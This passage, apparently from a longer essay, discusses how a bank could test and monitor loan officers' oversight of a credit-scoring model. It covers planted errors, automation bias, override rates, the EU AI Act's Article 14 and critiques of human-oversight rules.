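The bank could start by testing its own officers on closed loan files, so that mistakes in the trial don't harm any applicant. Each officer would assess 60 files, with the model's score shown for a randomly chosen half. The bank would also run the model alone on the same files. It knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so for rejected applicants it would need a panel of experienced officers to agree on an answer.

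The trial also needs planted errors, because real ones are too rare to measure precisely how often officers catch them. If 40 officers each see 30 scores and the model errs on 5% of files, the officers will have only 60 chances to catch an error. If they catch 60% of them, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Adding three planted errors per officer brings the total to 180 and cuts the margin to about 7 points, or somewhat more because officers differ in skill. But it also raises the error rate to 15%, and officers who notice may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as a score that relies on a job the applicant has since lost.

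Final decisions alone would not show which part of the officers' reasoning had changed, so the bank should record each part separately.

| What to measure | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Ask for a risk figure on each file | Estimates move towards planted errors |
| Decisions | Compare decisions at equal estimates | With the score, officers reject applicants they would otherwise approve |
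| Confidence | Ask how sure they are and compare this with how often they are right | Confidence rises more than accuracy |
| Evidence consulted | Log which documents they open | They stop opening documents the model doesn't use |
| Later unaided performance | Test everyone without the score some weeks later | Those who had the score do worse, or repeat its mistakes |

Asking for an estimate may itself change a decision, so Green and Chen gave the two tasks to different people. The bank could ask only some officers for estimates and check whether the others decide differently. The last measure needs another comparison group, made up of officers who never see a score during the trial, because an officer who sees scores on half of her files may apply what she learns from them to the other half.

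A trial on closed files can't show what happens when real applicants are waiting and phone calls interrupt the work. To test this, the bank could introduce the model for a random half of new applications, much as Grimon and Mills did with reports of child abuse. Their trial shows that an organisation can randomize access during urgent work, even with hundreds of staff. It did not include planted errors, which would have put children at risk. Researchers have used each part of the bank's trial in at least one experiment, but the full combination is a proposal.

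### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

Suppose the bank tests an old model and a new one on 1,000 files each. The old one gets 200 files wrong and the new one gets 100 wrong.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the officers correct | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 70 |
| Correct outputs the officers wrongly override | 40 of 800 (5%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
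| Final accuracy | 88.0% | 91.2% |

Accuracy rises by 3.2 points even though the share of errors that officers catch falls by half. Officers may be right to check less, since each check is now less likely to find an error, and the bank may be right to adopt the new model.

But the bank now depends more on the model. The officers added 8 percentage points to the old model's accuracy but add only 1.2 to the new model's. If a recession doubles the new model's errors to 200 and the officers carry on as before, 140 errors will get through and the officers will wrongly override 16 correct outputs. Accuracy will then fall to 84.4%, lower than with the old model. If the bank had recorded only the 91.2%, it would have had no warning of this.

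### Monitoring after launch

The easiest thing to monitor is the override rate, which is how often officers depart from the model. Some official guidance uses it to test whether human review is real. Green cites European and British documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should consider its decisions fully automated.

In the example, the override rate falls from 16% with the old model to 4.8% with the new one. Only part of this fall can be complacency, because the new model makes fewer errors and officers who stayed exactly as alert would override just 10.5% of its outputs. The rate also doesn't distinguish an officer who corrects 50 bad scores from one who wrongly changes 50 good ones, or show whether an officer who agreed with a score reached the same view independently. A target for overrides could make things worse, since the easiest way to meet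 it is to reject the model's advice at random.

Override rates are more useful when the bank breaks them down. Green suggests checking whether staff override a tool more often for one racial group than another. The bank could also check whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers approved against the model's advice. It can't do the same for applicants they rejected, unless it approves a few of them at random.

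Planted errors measure vigilance more directly. The software would occasionally put a closed file with a wrong score into an officer's queue, and tell her it was a test as soon as she decided. An officer who expects such tests also has more reason to check the scores. But the tests cover only the kinds of mistake the bank has thought of, and she may learn to recognise the test files.

Periodic unaided work, in which officers assess some files without the score, would show whether their own judgement is getting worse or drifting towards the model's. It may not be enough to prevent a decline, because the Polish doctors who found fewer growths after their hospitals introduced AI had continued to do many examinations without it, although there are other possible explanations for that result.

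The bank should also compare the time officers have with the time a proper check takes. An officer who handles 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If checking the payslips and phoning the employer takes 12 minutes, she could check at most 40 files even if she did nothing else, so a policy requiring her to check all 60 would only affect who is blamed for missed errors.

Regular planted errors, unaided days and minimum checking times are best regarded as proposals for protecting judgement in a permanent job, because the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments with trainee teachers and radiologists show that planting errors can measure how many errors people catch, but not that it keeps staff alert for years. Tests without the AI have revealed biases people had inherited from it, but such tests don't necessarily correct those biases. When people predicted students' grades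 with AI, extra time alone made almost no difference.

The officer can't do all of this monitoring herself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. At the bank, the officer would correct individual outputs, an analyst would watch for trends such as a rising error rate, and a compliance officer would enforce legal duties. The test of the whole arrangement would be how much it reduced the likelihood and severity of harm.

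### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring and medicine. *Article 14* requires providers (the companies that supply the systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

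They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they criticise it on three grounds.

One problem is that the rule asks for awareness of bias rather than less bias, so a provider might think a notice in the manual is enough. In the tissue experiments, most people noticed that the AI made mistakes but still picked up its bias.

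Another problem is that the duty falls on the provider, while the deployer, here the bank, controls many causes of over-reliance, such as workload. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible as well.

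The third is that the duty would be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves that someone was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine records such as the time an officer spent on each file. They also want the technical standards that accompany the law to refer to current research on all the relevant biases, not only this one.

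That would matter to the bank, because an officer can be aware of automation bias and still let a score change her decisions. If she keeps her own estimate of 30% but lends more cautiously, she hasn't over-relied on the output in the ordinary sense, so the article's wording about automation bias doesn't clearly cover her.

The bank can't avoid the rules by pointing out that an officer signs off every loan. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. A similar principle applies in EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision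 depends on it decisively, even when an employee can decide otherwise.

### When the rules apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for credit scoring and similar uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days earlier. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring.
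- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The rules do not apply to systems already in use before these dates unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces its model in 2027 and keeps the same design might therefore never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

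The EU said the delay was partly due to slow preparation of technical standards. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* listed three available drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None was specifically about human oversight. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

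Inspectors do not yet have a settled way to decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. The first is a checklist, which might ask whether someone has told the officers about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. The bank could tick both boxes even if its officers never caught an error. The second is to watch overseers at work and count how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override, as in the bank's trial. This requires expertise and money, and the result may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing people when its results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, so some testing seems worthwhile for decisions as serious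 as a loan.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

Green argues that such rules can do harm, drawing on 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents about government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that people be free to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

According to Green, people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt tools they would not trust to work alone. When something goes wrong, the person using the tool gets blamed.

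Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system were more responsible than those who used it.

A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to show a judge the score if it may never change a sentence.

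Green would instead require agencies to justify each tool in a written report, with evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would have to approve the report before the agency could use the tool.

Some replies accept the diagnosis and try to repair oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the worry that oversight merely legitimises imperfect systems, and asks when it is effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says the overseer must understand the system, have the power to change the outcome, and be willing to do the job attentively. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Green's criticism concerns one person judging one output, so it applies less to their layered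 version of oversight. That version is also fairly close to what Green proposes, since it moves most of the power from the person at the screen to the organisation.

A stronger reply is that people sometimes do improve on an algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues found this on average when people were better at the task than the AI. Grimon and Mills estimate that child-protection teams given an algorithm's score made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, and treated Hispanic and low-income families more fairly. They could not compare the two directly because the law and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone. The teams also had unusually good conditions, since they knew things that the score left out and discussed each case as a group.

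Green may also be too quick to call judges' overrides harmful. The main complaint is that judges often reject a recommendation to release a defendant, which raises detention rates. Some of those judges may have known something about the defendant that wasn't included in the score, so a higher detention rate doesn't prove they were wrong. This defence of the judges is weaker where they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

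These replies show that oversight can work, but not that it works wherever a law requires it. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore still seems right, and the bank's trial would provide some. If the trial finds that officers catch 30% of the model's errors, the bank can't use their presence to justify a model that would be unsafe if 70% of its errors got through. Even an officer who catches every error in a credit score can't decide whether the bank should be scoring people that way.
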